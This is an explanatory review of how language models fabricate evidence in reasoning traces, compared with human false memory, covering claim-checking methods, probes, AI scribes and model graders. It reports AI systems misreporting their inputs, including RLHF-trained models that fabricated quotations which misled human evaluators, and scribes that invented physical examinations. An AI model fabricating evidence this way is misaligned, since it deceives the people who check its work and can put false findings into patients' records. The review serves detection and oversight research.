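People can give a convincing source for something that never happened. In some word-list experiments, people who falsely remembered a word could also name the voice that had supposedly spoken it, according to Pérez-Mata and Diges. In other experiments, people see an accident and later read a false detail about it, such as the wrong road sign. Asking them where a detail came from, or how confident they are in it, has not reliably shown whether they saw it or only read it later.

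Sanders, Cowell and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting confidence without boosting performance*, write that people often express high confidence in sources they have misremembered. They argue that remembering an item well can make people wrongly believe they remember its source accurately.

How specifically people describe a memory's source still gives some indication, on average, of whether the memory is real. *Individual differences in susceptibility to false memories for COVID-19 fake news* asked people where they had come across true and fabricated news stories. Among the 836 who claimed to remember at least one of each kind, source specificity scores averaged 1.79 for true stories and 1.15 for fabricated ones. Scores for each kind typically varied by about a point around the average. A vague source is therefore some reason to doubt a memory, but a specific one doesn't show that the memory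 is real.

For models, the closest evidence comes from the word-pair experiments, in which models often attributed their own words to the user. Tan and colleagues asked whether an answer was true, which is a different question. The direct test would take an invented finding from a trace and ask the model that wrote it for the source, but this has largely not been tried.

If the model relied on its own earlier sentence about crackles, the answer "It was in the note" would give a reader no more reason to believe the finding than the trace did. Even a quoted line would prove nothing to a reader who couldn't check it against the note.

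## Detecting fabrications with the source or the model's internal signals

The software around a model can save everything the model receives, so a reviewer can often check a reasoning trace against its source, whereas someone assessing a witness's memory rarely has a recording of the crime. The saved copy has to match what reached the model. If the software cut a patient's file to fit the context window, and the model reports a finding that appears only in the missing pages, the finding is fabricated evidence even though it is in the full file.

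### Checking each claim against the input

With the input in hand, a person or a program can check a trace in four steps.

1. Split the trace into claims that could be true or false separately. *ProvenanceTrace* (2026), which describes a checking system for businesses, gives the example of a sentence that reports a company's revenue and its net income. Each figure needs its own check.
2. Mark the claims that the trace presents as given or observed. Conclusions such as "likely pneumonia" and general medical facts need a different kind of check.
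3. Search the whole input for a passage that supports each marked claim.
4. Label the claim *supported* if the input states it, *entailed* if it necessarily follows from the input, *openly assumed* if the trace marks it as a guess, and *fabricated* otherwise.

For example, a model given the note about the patient who has had a fever and a cough for three days might write this trace: "The patient has had a fever and a cough for three days. The cough therefore began less than a week ago. I will assume there are no drug allergies. Crackles on auscultation support pneumonia."

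| Claim | Presented as given? | Support in the note | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever for three days | Yes | Stated | Supported |
| Cough for three days | Yes | Stated | Supported |
| Cough began less than a week ago | Yes | Follows from "three days" | Entailed |
| No drug allergies | No | None | Openly assumed |
| Someone listened to the chest | Yes | None | Fabricated |
| They heard crackles | Yes | None | Fabricated |
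| Crackles are a sign of pneumonia | No, general knowledge | Not needed | Check in a textbook |

Two of the five claims presented as given (40%) are fabricated. A checker working sentence by sentence would find a fabrication in one sentence out of four (25%). Fabrication rates from different audits are therefore comparable only if the audits split traces by the same rules.

The search can reject a supported claim or accept an unsupported one. If the note mentions "rales", an older word for crackles, a program that looks only for "crackles" will wrongly flag the claim. If the note says "no crackles", the same program may find the word and accept the claim. A small checking model in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) made both kinds of error. It accepted some claims because they shared words with the source, mishandled negations, and rejected other claims because the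 source didn't spell out every part. Numbers need particular care, and *ProvenanceTrace* compares their units and scale as well as their values.

A language model used as the checker might also accept the crackles because they fit pneumonia. To guard against this, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, blank out the passages that a step in the trace cites and run the checker again. If the checker is about as likely to accept the claim as before, those passages can't have been the main reason it accepted the claim.

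### Removing one detail from the input

Claim-by-claim checking finds fabrications but doesn't show why the model produced them. Lure experiments suggest a way to find out more. Researchers could write a note that includes crackles, make a copy that omits only the crackles, run a model 100 times on each, and count how many traces from each version report crackles as an observed finding.

Any report of crackles from the shortened note is a fabrication, so it may seem unnecessary to run the full note at all. These invented results for three models show why it matters:

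| | Reports crackles when the note includes them | Reports crackles when the note omits them | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 30% | 2.17 |
| Model B | 32% | 30% | 0.06 |
| Model C | 6% | 5% | 0.09 |

Models A and B fabricate equally often, but only A's reports depend much on the note. Model C's 5% fabrication rate makes it look careful, but it almost never mentions crackles even when the note does. The d′ values are only rough, because leaving crackles out of a trace is not the same as answering "no" to a question about them, so the two percentages are safer to report.

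Researchers could also repeat the test with an unusual detail, such as a rash on one elbow, to see whether typicality matters. If the model fills gaps from a schema, it should restore the missing crackles far more often than the missing rash.

Removing a detail takes care because the remaining input can reveal it. *BEAF* (2024), which compares models' answers before and after an object is removed from a picture, warns that a leftover tail can reveal that there was a cat. In a medical note, "ordered an X-ray because of the chest findings" would hint at the deleted crackles. Karim and colleagues replace the missing content with a redaction marker, which preserves the layout but lets the model detect that something was removed. Removing too much causes a different problem. *MM-SCALE* (2026) replaces whole images with a grey patch and cautions that models may react to the unusual input as well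 as to the loss of evidence.

Outputs also vary between runs of the same prompt, so *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reran 354 forecasting prompts unchanged and tested versions with one news article removed. A change counts as an effect of the missing article only if it is larger than the usual variation between runs.

The closest existing test, *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), pairs 452 photos with copies edited to remove one essential part of an object. Models often reported the missing part as visible.

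*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in three driving models. The researchers edited camera images to erase objects that the models had cited as reasons for a manoeuvre, such as a stopped truck. They discarded images that still showed traces of the erased object, such as the red glow of a car's tail lights. When the models ran again on the remaining images, none of their new explanations cited the missing object.

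The two results are compatible if expectations cause the additions. A road without a stopped truck is ordinary, so nothing prompts a model to put the truck back, but an object without an essential part is unusual, which could prompt a model to fill in the part. The studies also used different models and questions, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

A test can also replace the detail instead of deleting it. In the study that included the Confucius example, Li and colleagues swapped names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts for others of the same type and counted how often the original names reappeared in models' summaries and answers. A doctor's note could say "chest clear" where it used to say "crackles". If the model still reports crackles, it can't be making a sensible guess about something the doctor left out. But it may be correcting an apparent mistake, so this test measures something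 slightly different from the deletion test.

### Signals inside the model

Some readers don't have time to check a source. Developers and anyone running an open model can also look at the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. They can train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict something from these numbers, such as whether an answer is wrong.

Ben-Levi and colleagues trained probes to predict mirages in two models that did have an image, Ovis2.5 2B and Qwen3 32B VL. An answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image, so they ran each question with and without it. They labelled an answer a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, and genuine if the model's response without the image was that it couldn't tell.

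They also reworded each question several times and looked for cases where one wording produced a mirage and another didn't. Training on these pairs makes it harder for a probe to succeed just by recognising the topic. The table gives accuracy on balanced test sets, where guessing would score 50%.

| | Radiology questions | College-level questions | Expert medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, activations with the image | 75.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
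| Ovis, words of the response only | 61.9% | 57.7% | 66.7% |
| Ovis, change in activations when the image is added | 97.4% | 90.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, activations with the image | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| Qwen, words of the response only | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen, change in activations when the image is added | 96.0% | 79.4% | 76.2% |

The probes that scored above 90% use activations from both runs, and their labels depend on how similar the two answers were. These probes may largely be detecting that similarity, which a reader with both answers could see directly. Probes that use a single run are more relevant to practice, but their scores are modest. A single probe for all three sets of questions reached only 61.2% for Qwen.

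The labels don't identify fabricated evidence either. A model might correctly describe a fracture that it would also have guessed without the X-ray, and the study would count that answer as a mirage.

#### When a model neglects supplied facts

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, studied cases in which the model answered wrongly even though the input contained the right facts. They gave Llama 2 7B questions about films and a list of facts, such as a film's release year, and calculated two measures.

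The attention measure is the share of attention going to the few facts that link the question directly to the correct answer, minus the share going to the other facts. The alignment measure compares the model's internal state at each word of its answer with its representation of the relevant facts, and keeps the closest match:

alignment = average over answer words of max cos(h, g)

Here *h* is the internal state, *g* represents one supporting fact, and cos is close to 1 when the two point in nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues interpret low alignment as a failure in the *feed-forward layers*, the parts of a model thought to store much of what it learned in training. But they take *h* from the model's second-to-last layer, and *h* there also reflects attention, so the measure can't isolate the effect of the feed-forward layers.

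When attention was widely spread, 5.0% of answers to single-step questions were wrong if alignment was high and 22.2% if it was low. On two-step questions, the group with low alignment and narrowly focused attention did worst, with 54.4% wrong. On questions about tables, every group was wrong 81% to 88% of the time. Low alignment was therefore a warning sign in all three settings, though a weak one for tables, while what the attention pattern indicated depended on the task.

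A detector that combined the two measures had an AUROC of 83% for Llama 2 7B and 85% for Qwen2.5 7B on single-step film questions. The best of six simpler methods scored 69% and 50%. However, the published method builds both measures from the direct facts, which it finds by tracing a path from the question to the correct answer, so calculating the measures this way requires already knowing the answer.

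A model can also keep the right information internally and fail to use it. Karim and colleagues gave small models prompts such as "KEY1 = apple", followed by filler text and a competing value, and asked for the value of KEY1. When Qwen2.5 3B gave a wrong value, a probe could still recover the correct one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. In a test with longer filler, repeating the correct value near the question raised the model's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. These were artificial lists, but if the same thing happens with clinical notes, repeating the examination findings just before the model answers might help more than further medical training.

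#### Detectors built on reasoning

A probe for fabricated evidence should ideally judge each sentence of a trace. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained such a probe using labels from Claude for whether each sentence introduced incorrect or unsupported information. Its AUROC was between 87% and 93% on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

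The probe was less useful early in a trace, where detection matters most because an invented finding can influence everything after it. With a fixed alarm threshold on Llama 3.1 8B, probes of this kind caught only about a third of the faulty sentences in the first third of a trace, but over 80% in the last third. The labels also combine false statements about the world with unsupported claims about the input, and the labelling process took into account whether the final answer was correct.

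Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026). Their probe predicted whether Qwen3 had solved a mathematics problem with an AUROC of 81%. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 77% to 78%. They also tried to find the step after which the model almost never recovered. No single probe located it better than guessing a late step from the length of the trace.

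The two studies had different targets, since a sentence can be wrong without making the answer wrong. Lu and colleagues compared their probe only with other probes, so it isn't clear how much of its accuracy an ordinary text classifier could match.

In *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) slightly disturb a model's internal state at the end of its reasoning trace, let it answer again, and record whether the answer changes. A small added network learns from these examples to recognise answers that change easily, so detection doesn't require repeated runs. This raised hallucination detection on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, to 86.6%.

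This method judges final answers and, like comparing repeated samples, it could miss an error that the model makes consistently.

None of these detectors learned specifically from fabricated evidence. The paired notes would be better training examples because researchers would know whether each reported finding was in the input. They could then test the probe on a different disease to see whether it had learned anything more general than the signs of pneumonia.

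### Looking for false memories in the brain

Brain researchers have looked for a comparable internal sign in people. According to the *sensory reactivation hypothesis*, remembering a real event revives some of the brain activity involved in perceiving it, and a false memory has less of this activity to revive.

Early results were encouraging. Pérez-Mata and Diges describe a study in which people listened to lists of related words. An area that processes sound was more active when people recognised words they had heard than when they falsely recognised words they hadn't, although a later study with a different scanning method didn't find this. In 2004, Scott Slotnick and Daniel Schacter tested memory for abstract shapes. Early visual areas responded more strongly to shapes people had seen than to similar ones they falsely recognised, while later visual areas responded about equally to both.

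Later reviews are cautious. Lentoor (2023), in *Cognitive and neural mechanisms underlying false memories*, suggests that imagining and perceiving may overlap in the brain, which could lead people to mistake imagined events for real ones. *Evidence of memory from brain data* describes the overall support for sensory reactivation as mixed, and true and false memories activate many of the same areas. Pérez-Mata and Diges conclude that recordings of the brain's electrical activity give less consistent results than studies of people's behaviour. Most of these findings, like the differences in richness of detail, are averages over many memories.

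In one of the imaging studies they review, brain activity seemed to depend more on whether people believed they had encountered a word before than on whether they had. Probes could have the same weakness. If a model treats the crackles as part of the note, its activations may look much as they would if the note had mentioned them. The sensory clue also has no obvious equivalent in a model, because the note and the model's own earlier sentences both reach it as text.

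The studies of mirages and neglected facts measured only correlations, but brain researchers have gone further and tested causes. In three studies, they passed a weak electric current over the left anterior temporal lobe, an area involved in word meaning, and false memories of missing words fell substantially. The equivalent experiment on a model would be to change the activations that a probe relies on and see whether the model fabricates less.

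### How often an alarm is right

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if fabrications are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fabricated claims (its *sensitivity*) and passes 95% of genuine ones (its *specificity*). The table shows the results for every 100 fabricated claims.

| Share of claims fabricated | Genuine claims | Fabrications caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
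|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 7 | 600 | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| 4.3% | 2,226 | 90 | 111 | 45% |
| One in 100 | 9,900 | 90 | 495 | 15% |

In symbols, if *p* is the share of claims that are fabricated,

share of alarms that are right = 0.90p / [0.90p + 0.05(1 − p)]

In their chemistry audit, Li and colleagues found that the lowest fabrication rate among the released models was roughly one in seven, and that the rate was 4.3% after their extra training. If training made fabrications rarer in this way, a larger share of the same checker's alarms would be false, although there would be fewer fabrications to miss.

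The detector for neglected facts shows a similar effect. Its AUROC was slightly higher for Qwen than for Llama, but only 40% of its alarms were correct for Qwen, compared with 56% for Llama. Qwen probably gave wrong answers much less often. When a simple method caught 97% of Qwen's wrong answers, only 6% of its alarms were correct, while one that caught 93% of Llama's was correct in 15% of its alarms.

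A second check can help if it fails for different reasons. In the last row of the table, sending every flagged claim to another checker with the same accuracy but unrelated errors would leave 81 fabrications and about 25 false alarms, so 77% of the claims still flagged would be fabrications. A second program that also fails to recognise "rales" wouldn't help with that claim, but a doctor could settle it immediately by opening the note.

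## Why people who check text miss details that fit

People who check text often approve false details that they could have caught. Suppose a senior doctor reads the model's trace about the patient with a fever and a cough, has the note available, and still approves the sentence about crackles. At least four explanations are possible.

The doctor may have read the note earlier and now misremember it as mentioning crackles. They may compare the sentence with the note and accept it as close enough in meaning. They may never look at the note. Or they may accept the sentence because they trust its author or it reads well. Only misremembering the note is a false memory, like those of the jurors and diagnosticians who recognised evidence they had never seen.

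One way to tell these explanations apart is to ask the doctor afterwards what the note says about the patient's chest.

| Explanation | The doctor's likely answer | What should reduce the errors |
|---|---|---|
| False memory of the note | "It mentions crackles" | Rereading the note |
| Close match in meaning | Often correct: "It mentions no chest examination" | Drawing attention to the exact detail |
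| Note never consulted | "I don't know" | More time, or having to mark the supporting line |
| Trust in the author or style | "I don't know", or whatever the trace says | Hiding the author's name, or using rougher prose |

False memory and close matching both predict that a doctor will miss a typical detail such as crackles more often than an odd one such as a rash on one elbow. If the doctor misses details because they don't open the note, typicality matters only because an odd detail might prompt them to open it. The explanations can combine, since a doctor who trusts the model has less reason to check.

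### The Moses illusion

Many people answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson reported this *Moses illusion* in 1981. Büttner's doctoral thesis, *Moses and the Ark* (2002), tabulates their results alongside those from two decades of later experiments. In Erickson and Mattson's first experiment, which used only four distorted questions, people missed the wrong name 52% of the time. When people judged statements instead of answering questions, the figure was 26.5%. The researchers also tested whether people knew the correct facts, so ignorance doesn't explain the illusion.

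In 1991, Reder and Kusbit tested several other explanations. Studying the relevant facts just beforehand reduced the error rate only from 35% to 31% across two experiments, and from 29% to 24% in another, so trouble remembering whose Ark it was does not seem to explain most of the errors. When the words appeared one at a time, people who missed the error had spent longer on the wrong name than on other content words, which suggests they had not simply skipped it. They also weren't ignoring the mistake out of politeness, because their instructions were to point out such mistakes. Reder and Kusbit concluded that people compare a question with what they know and accept an imperfect match.

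*The Moses illusion* describes a later version of this account, in which a quick first check flags possible mismatches and only flagged words get a careful second look. The first check misses Moses because he and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water. The illusion disappears if the question names Nixon instead.

Van Oostendorp and de Mul, van Oostendorp and Kok, and van Jaarsveld and colleagues all measured the effect of closeness in meaning. The table shows how often people accepted a false statement:

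| Experiment | Wrong word closely related to the right one | Wrong word less closely related |
|---|---|---|
| Van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990) | 29% | 16% |
| Van Oostendorp and Kok (1990) | 30% | 17% |
| The same, after people learned to associate the wrong word with the topic | 44% | 32% |
| Van Jaarsveld and colleagues (1997) | 25% | 10% |

The third row is the most informative. People had practised giving the wrong word in response to other words from the sentence, as if they had learned to answer "Moses" on seeing "Ark". The practice made them miss more errors, though it gave them no reason to believe the false statement. A doctor who has seen crackles and pneumonia together hundreds of times has had similar practice.

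Whether people notice an error also depends on the situation the sentence describes. In 1993, Barton and Sanford asked people where the survivors of a crash should be buried. Depending on the wording, 73% to 93% noticed the problem when the question was about a bicycle crash, but only 26% to 46% did when it was about a plane crash, which burial fits much better. In another version, only 23% noticed anything wrong with burying "the surviving dead". That contradiction was in the question itself, so people didn't need to remember a source to notice it.

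Warnings reduce the illusion but don't eliminate it. In another experiment by van Jaarsveld and colleagues, people missed 33% of the errors when the instructions gave equal weight to speed and accuracy, and 18% when the instructions stressed accuracy. So people missed some errors because they weren't looking closely, but they missed others even when they searched deliberately.

Emphasising the incorrect word can work better than a general warning. In a French experiment by Brédart and Modolo, people accepted only 9% of false statements when the sentence emphasised the incorrect word, as in "It was Moses who...", compared with 34% when it emphasised another word.

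Some of these improvements may be changes in response bias. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) printed the wrong word in capitals and told people that capitals might help, which reduced errors from 36% to 23%. Büttner notes that this was at least partly because people became more willing to call any question faulty. Without the hint, capitals reduced errors only from 32% to 27%, but people did get better at telling faulty questions from sound ones. When people were first asked a question that stressed how the right and wrong names differed, the error rate was 30%, compared with 42% after an irrelevant question. Stressing what the names had in common made no difference.

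These experiments are strong evidence that people accept close matches without any false memory. They can't show how often people fail to open a document, because participants had none and checked statements against their own knowledge. A person who never tries to remember whose Ark it was gives the same answer as one who tries and accepts a near match.

Daneman and Stainton (1993), in *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*, used a writing and proofreading task to test the common intuition that people find it harder to spot errors in their own writing than in someone else's. This may be because writing a text makes it feel more familiar than reading it does. Proofreaders who know what a sentence should say may see the words they expect, even with the text in front of them. A doctor checking an AI-drafted note should have less of this familiarity because they didn't write it,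 but they still know what such notes usually say.

### Graders with the passage in view

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best experiment on people grading fabricated support for an answer. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The reward usually comes from a second model trained to imitate people's ratings.

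Wen and colleagues gave 35 evaluators two-choice questions about long passages. The evaluators saw the passage, the model's answer and its supporting argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. They didn't know whether an argument came from the model before or after RLHF. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

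| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The models' accuracy barely improved. When the reward was based on ratings of similar arguments, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

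The models already fabricated evidence before RLHF, but it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. Evaluators found the evidence fabricated after RLHF more convincing. In one example, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with quotations full of economic statistics, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. An evaluator responded, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

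Besides fabricating evidence, the trained models argued more consistently, made subtler logical errors and picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. Wen and colleagues don't report how many of the evaluators' extra errors came from each of these changes, so the rise of roughly 24 percentage points on the reading tasks doesn't measure missed fabrications alone.

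The design rules out some explanations. Evaluators couldn't have trusted one version more because of its name, and they used the full three minutes for both, so they hadn't stopped trying. False memory probably played little part because they could reread the passage at any time, although someone could still misremember a paragraph they had read two minutes earlier.

It is harder to tell whether evaluators were persuaded by the style or didn't consult the source. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Evaluators had about three minutes. They may have looked for a quotation and failed to find it, or never looked. Recording which parts of the passage they read, or giving some of them enough time to read it all, would help to show which happened. Even with more time, evaluators might not notice when the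 model quotes a real line out of context.

### Clinicians signing AI-drafted notes

Many doctors now use *AI scribes*, which listen to a consultation and draft the visit note. The note is a finished document rather than a reasoning trace, but the doctor who signs it has to catch the same kind of invented observation.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. Two of the three wrote up physical examinations for consultations that took place by telephone. On one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the scribe's note included a physical examination section describing the rash. The audit counted 42 findings of this kind from ten consultations, although it sometimes counted the same error more than once.

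In these cases, the scribes had presented what patients said as what clinicians had observed. A reader who compares only the content may therefore find a match for every word. "There is a rash" is very close to "the patient reports a rash", but it wrongly implies that the clinician saw the rash. Telephone calls would be a good setting for testing the four explanations, because a clinician who has just put down the phone is unlikely to falsely remember examining the caller.

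Fox and colleagues didn't study clinicians signing these notes, so their audit can't show how many invented examinations would reach a patient's record. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. In a California pilot, 31 physicians used a scribe for two months and rated 356 of its drafts, mostly on the day of the visit. They reported hallucinations in 41 drafts (11.5%) and rated nine of these as a potentially serious risk to the patient if nobody corrected them. In a separate set of 960 notes, 143 (14.9%) went through unedited.

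The 14.9% of notes left untouched doesn't measure how many errors got through. Physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated, so they could have corrected every error they saw and still left 15% of notes untouched. The 11.5% doesn't measure missed errors either, because it includes only the hallucinations that physicians noticed. Researchers would need to compare the signed notes with recordings of the visits to count the errors that remained. Physicians in this pilot typically judged drafts about four hours after their own visits, so false memories of those visits could also have hidden some errors.

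According to *For the record*, a 2026 review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, or about an eighth of the original rate. Checking might work less well on notes from AI scribes, a newer technology, because a misheard word often makes a sentence odd, while an invented examination usually reads well. The same paper reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, a substantial part of a short appointment.

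Clinicians do catch some invented details that fit. In the trial reported in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of staff who answered a survey had noticed hallucinations, including invented weights and blood pressures. Some staff also found that the AI scribe leaned towards particular diagnoses and their typical features.

*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an invented detail that a clinician caught by going back to the full record. An AI summary stated that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the disease was getting worse, which is a common reason for a higher dose. The record showed that the patient had simply tolerated the starting dose, and the repeat blood test hadn't been done yet.

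**The effect of trust is harder to isolate.** *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot covering 100 hospital admissions. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of AI-written summaries than of physician-written ones, but senior doctors then flagged more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones. This raised concerns about *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But junior doctors could have checked both kinds equally carefully if the AI summaries needed fewer wording changes and contained more factual errors from the start.

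*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which Kaur and colleagues had 49 healthcare professionals evaluate ten replies to patients by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors. The AI replies scored significantly higher for readability and empathy but not for accuracy, so better style doesn't necessarily mean better accuracy. The evaluators recognised the AI replies as AI-written 73% of the time, so removing the author's name doesn't fully hide who wrote a text. Showing the same reply under different names would be a cleaner test of trust.

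*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used AI-drafted replies and nearly always edited the ones they sent. The drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies, so many of these edits may have been cuts rather than corrections.

Researchers need to know how many errors a text contains to measure how many people miss. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which researchers planted serious errors in three of the six ChatGPT diagnostic recommendations that 72 physicians could consult. A similar trial for visit notes could add false findings to the drafts, such as crackles in some and a rash on one elbow in others, vary the author's name, and record whether each physician opened the transcript. Asking the physicians afterwards what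 was in the transcript would separate those who misremembered it from those who had never looked.

**People who check flagged errors can make the opposite mistake and accept false flags.** Fox and colleagues used AI models to flag possible errors in the scribes' notes, then asked two clinicians, who had the full note and transcript, to judge samples of the flags. The samples included flags that the models had later rejected. One clinician accepted 29 of 30 flags and the other accepted all 16, including every rejected one. Many of the rejected flags may well have been real errors that the models' strict rules excluded. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether nearly all the flags were right or whether clinicians tend to accept a flag when asked to check it. Adding flags known to be false would distinguish the two explanations.

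## Whether model graders miss fabrications for the same reasons

Developers often have one language model grade another's work because people are slower and cost more. A model that checks the trace about pneumonia usually gets the doctor's note and the trace in the same prompt. Unless software has shortened the note, forgetting can't explain why the grader accepts the fabricated crackles, but the other explanations for human misses still could. The grader may accept a near match, or accept a claim because of its author or style. It may also neglect the note, meaning that the note is in the prompt but doesn't affect the verdict.

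### Graders that override the reference

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested for neglect by changing the source. They gave thirteen models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. Then they replaced the reference with a wrong one. One question was how many campuses the University of California has. With the reference changed from 10 to 126, a grader should accept "126" and reject "10". The reference was only a word or short phrase, so no grader could have failed to find the relevant part.

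Across the four question datasets, accuracy generally fell least on one made up largely of "who" questions and most on science questions. The table shows the science results when the new reference was a random answer of the same type.

| Grader | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Matching answers rejected after the swap | Contradicted answers accepted after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
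| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 86.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 1.2% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 85.3% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 5.6% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 81.7% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 7.3% | 76.0% |

GPT-4o rejected almost every answer and scored 49.8%, about what guessing would give. Most of its errors were rejections of answers that matched the reference. A grader that does this might flag a real but surprising finding in a patient's note as fabricated.

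The last column is closer to the problem of the crackles. It shows how often a grader accepted a true answer that contradicted the reference. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 did worse here than the ordinary ones, although their overall accuracy was higher. The 4-billion-parameter version accepted 76.0% of such answers. It accepted only 3.3% of wrong answers when the reference was correct, so it could reject an answer that didn't match the reference.

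Lee and colleagues attribute the errors to parametric knowledge. As a control, they replaced the original reference with the grader's own answer on questions where the two differed. The drop in accuracy nearly disappeared, so swapping the reference accounts for little of the drop by itself.

On those questions, however, it was the original reference that contradicted the grader's answer, and the graders followed it about equally well. If every such conflict caused errors, accuracy should have been lower with the original reference. Perhaps the graders were unsure of their mistaken answers, or recognised the right answer when they saw it.

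Other results also suggest that how firmly a model has learned a fact affects its grading. Graders did worse on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) also reports that model graders reject some updates to familiar facts even when a source supports them.

Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference helped only partly, reducing its loss of accuracy on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points. But asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points. The researchers read 50 traces in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the grader had used outside knowledge to overrule the reference.

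Someone who sees "126 campuses" in an answer key has good reason to suspect a mistake. But a grader that relies on its own medical knowledge the same way will find nothing wrong with the crackles.

### Near matches with the answer in view

Random reference swaps lowered accuracy more than plausible ones. GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell to 49.8% with random references and to 77.1% with plausible ones. In the Moses illusion, by contrast, people miss a plausible wrong name more often than an implausible one.

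The two results measure different errors. After a swap, graders mostly erred by refusing to follow the reference, and a strange reference gives them more reason to refuse. The closer parallel to the Moses illusion is a correct reference paired with a wrong candidate answer. For example, the reference might be that Iceland is made up of volcanoes, while the candidate answer is glaciers. The table shows how often graders accepted such wrong answers on the science questions.

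| Grader | Random wrong answer accepted | Plausible wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.5% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 14.5% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 2.6% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 | 4.8% | 1.1% |

Ten of the thirteen graders accepted plausible wrong answers more often than random ones, as people do. The three exceptions were the GPT models, which rarely accepted either kind. So weaker graders seem to miss some wrong answers because they resemble the right one, even when the right one is in the same prompt. People in the Moses experiments had to compare the statement with their own memory, so their error rates aren't directly comparable with the graders'.

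### Finding the evidence and ruling against it

A one-phrase reference gives a grader little evidence to weigh. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, instead gave graders claims with several pieces of evidence that human annotators had collected. The graders could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. The dataset's label was "conflicting" for 150 claims, and the prompt explained at length when to use that label. Four recent models still answered that the evidence supported or refuted the claim in 21.3% to 48.0% of these cases.

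In a new conversation, Xu then asked the same models only whether the evidence pointed both ways, and required a quotation for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra found evidence on both sides for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had chosen one side. Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. Both models rarely reported two sides when the evidence was one-sided and they had judged it correctly. The other two models failed a reliability check on this question, so their results are hard to interpret.

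This resembles asking the doctor afterwards what the note says, except that a model can reread the evidence when it answers. A correct answer therefore shows only that the model can find the opposing evidence, which it may not have used during grading.

A second version of the test avoids that difficulty. Xu had the graders list the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra chose a side on 27 of the conflicting claims, and for 18 of those it had listed evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 chose a side on 33 and had listed opposing evidence for 23. Better searching wouldn't have prevented these errors, because the graders had already found the opposing evidence.

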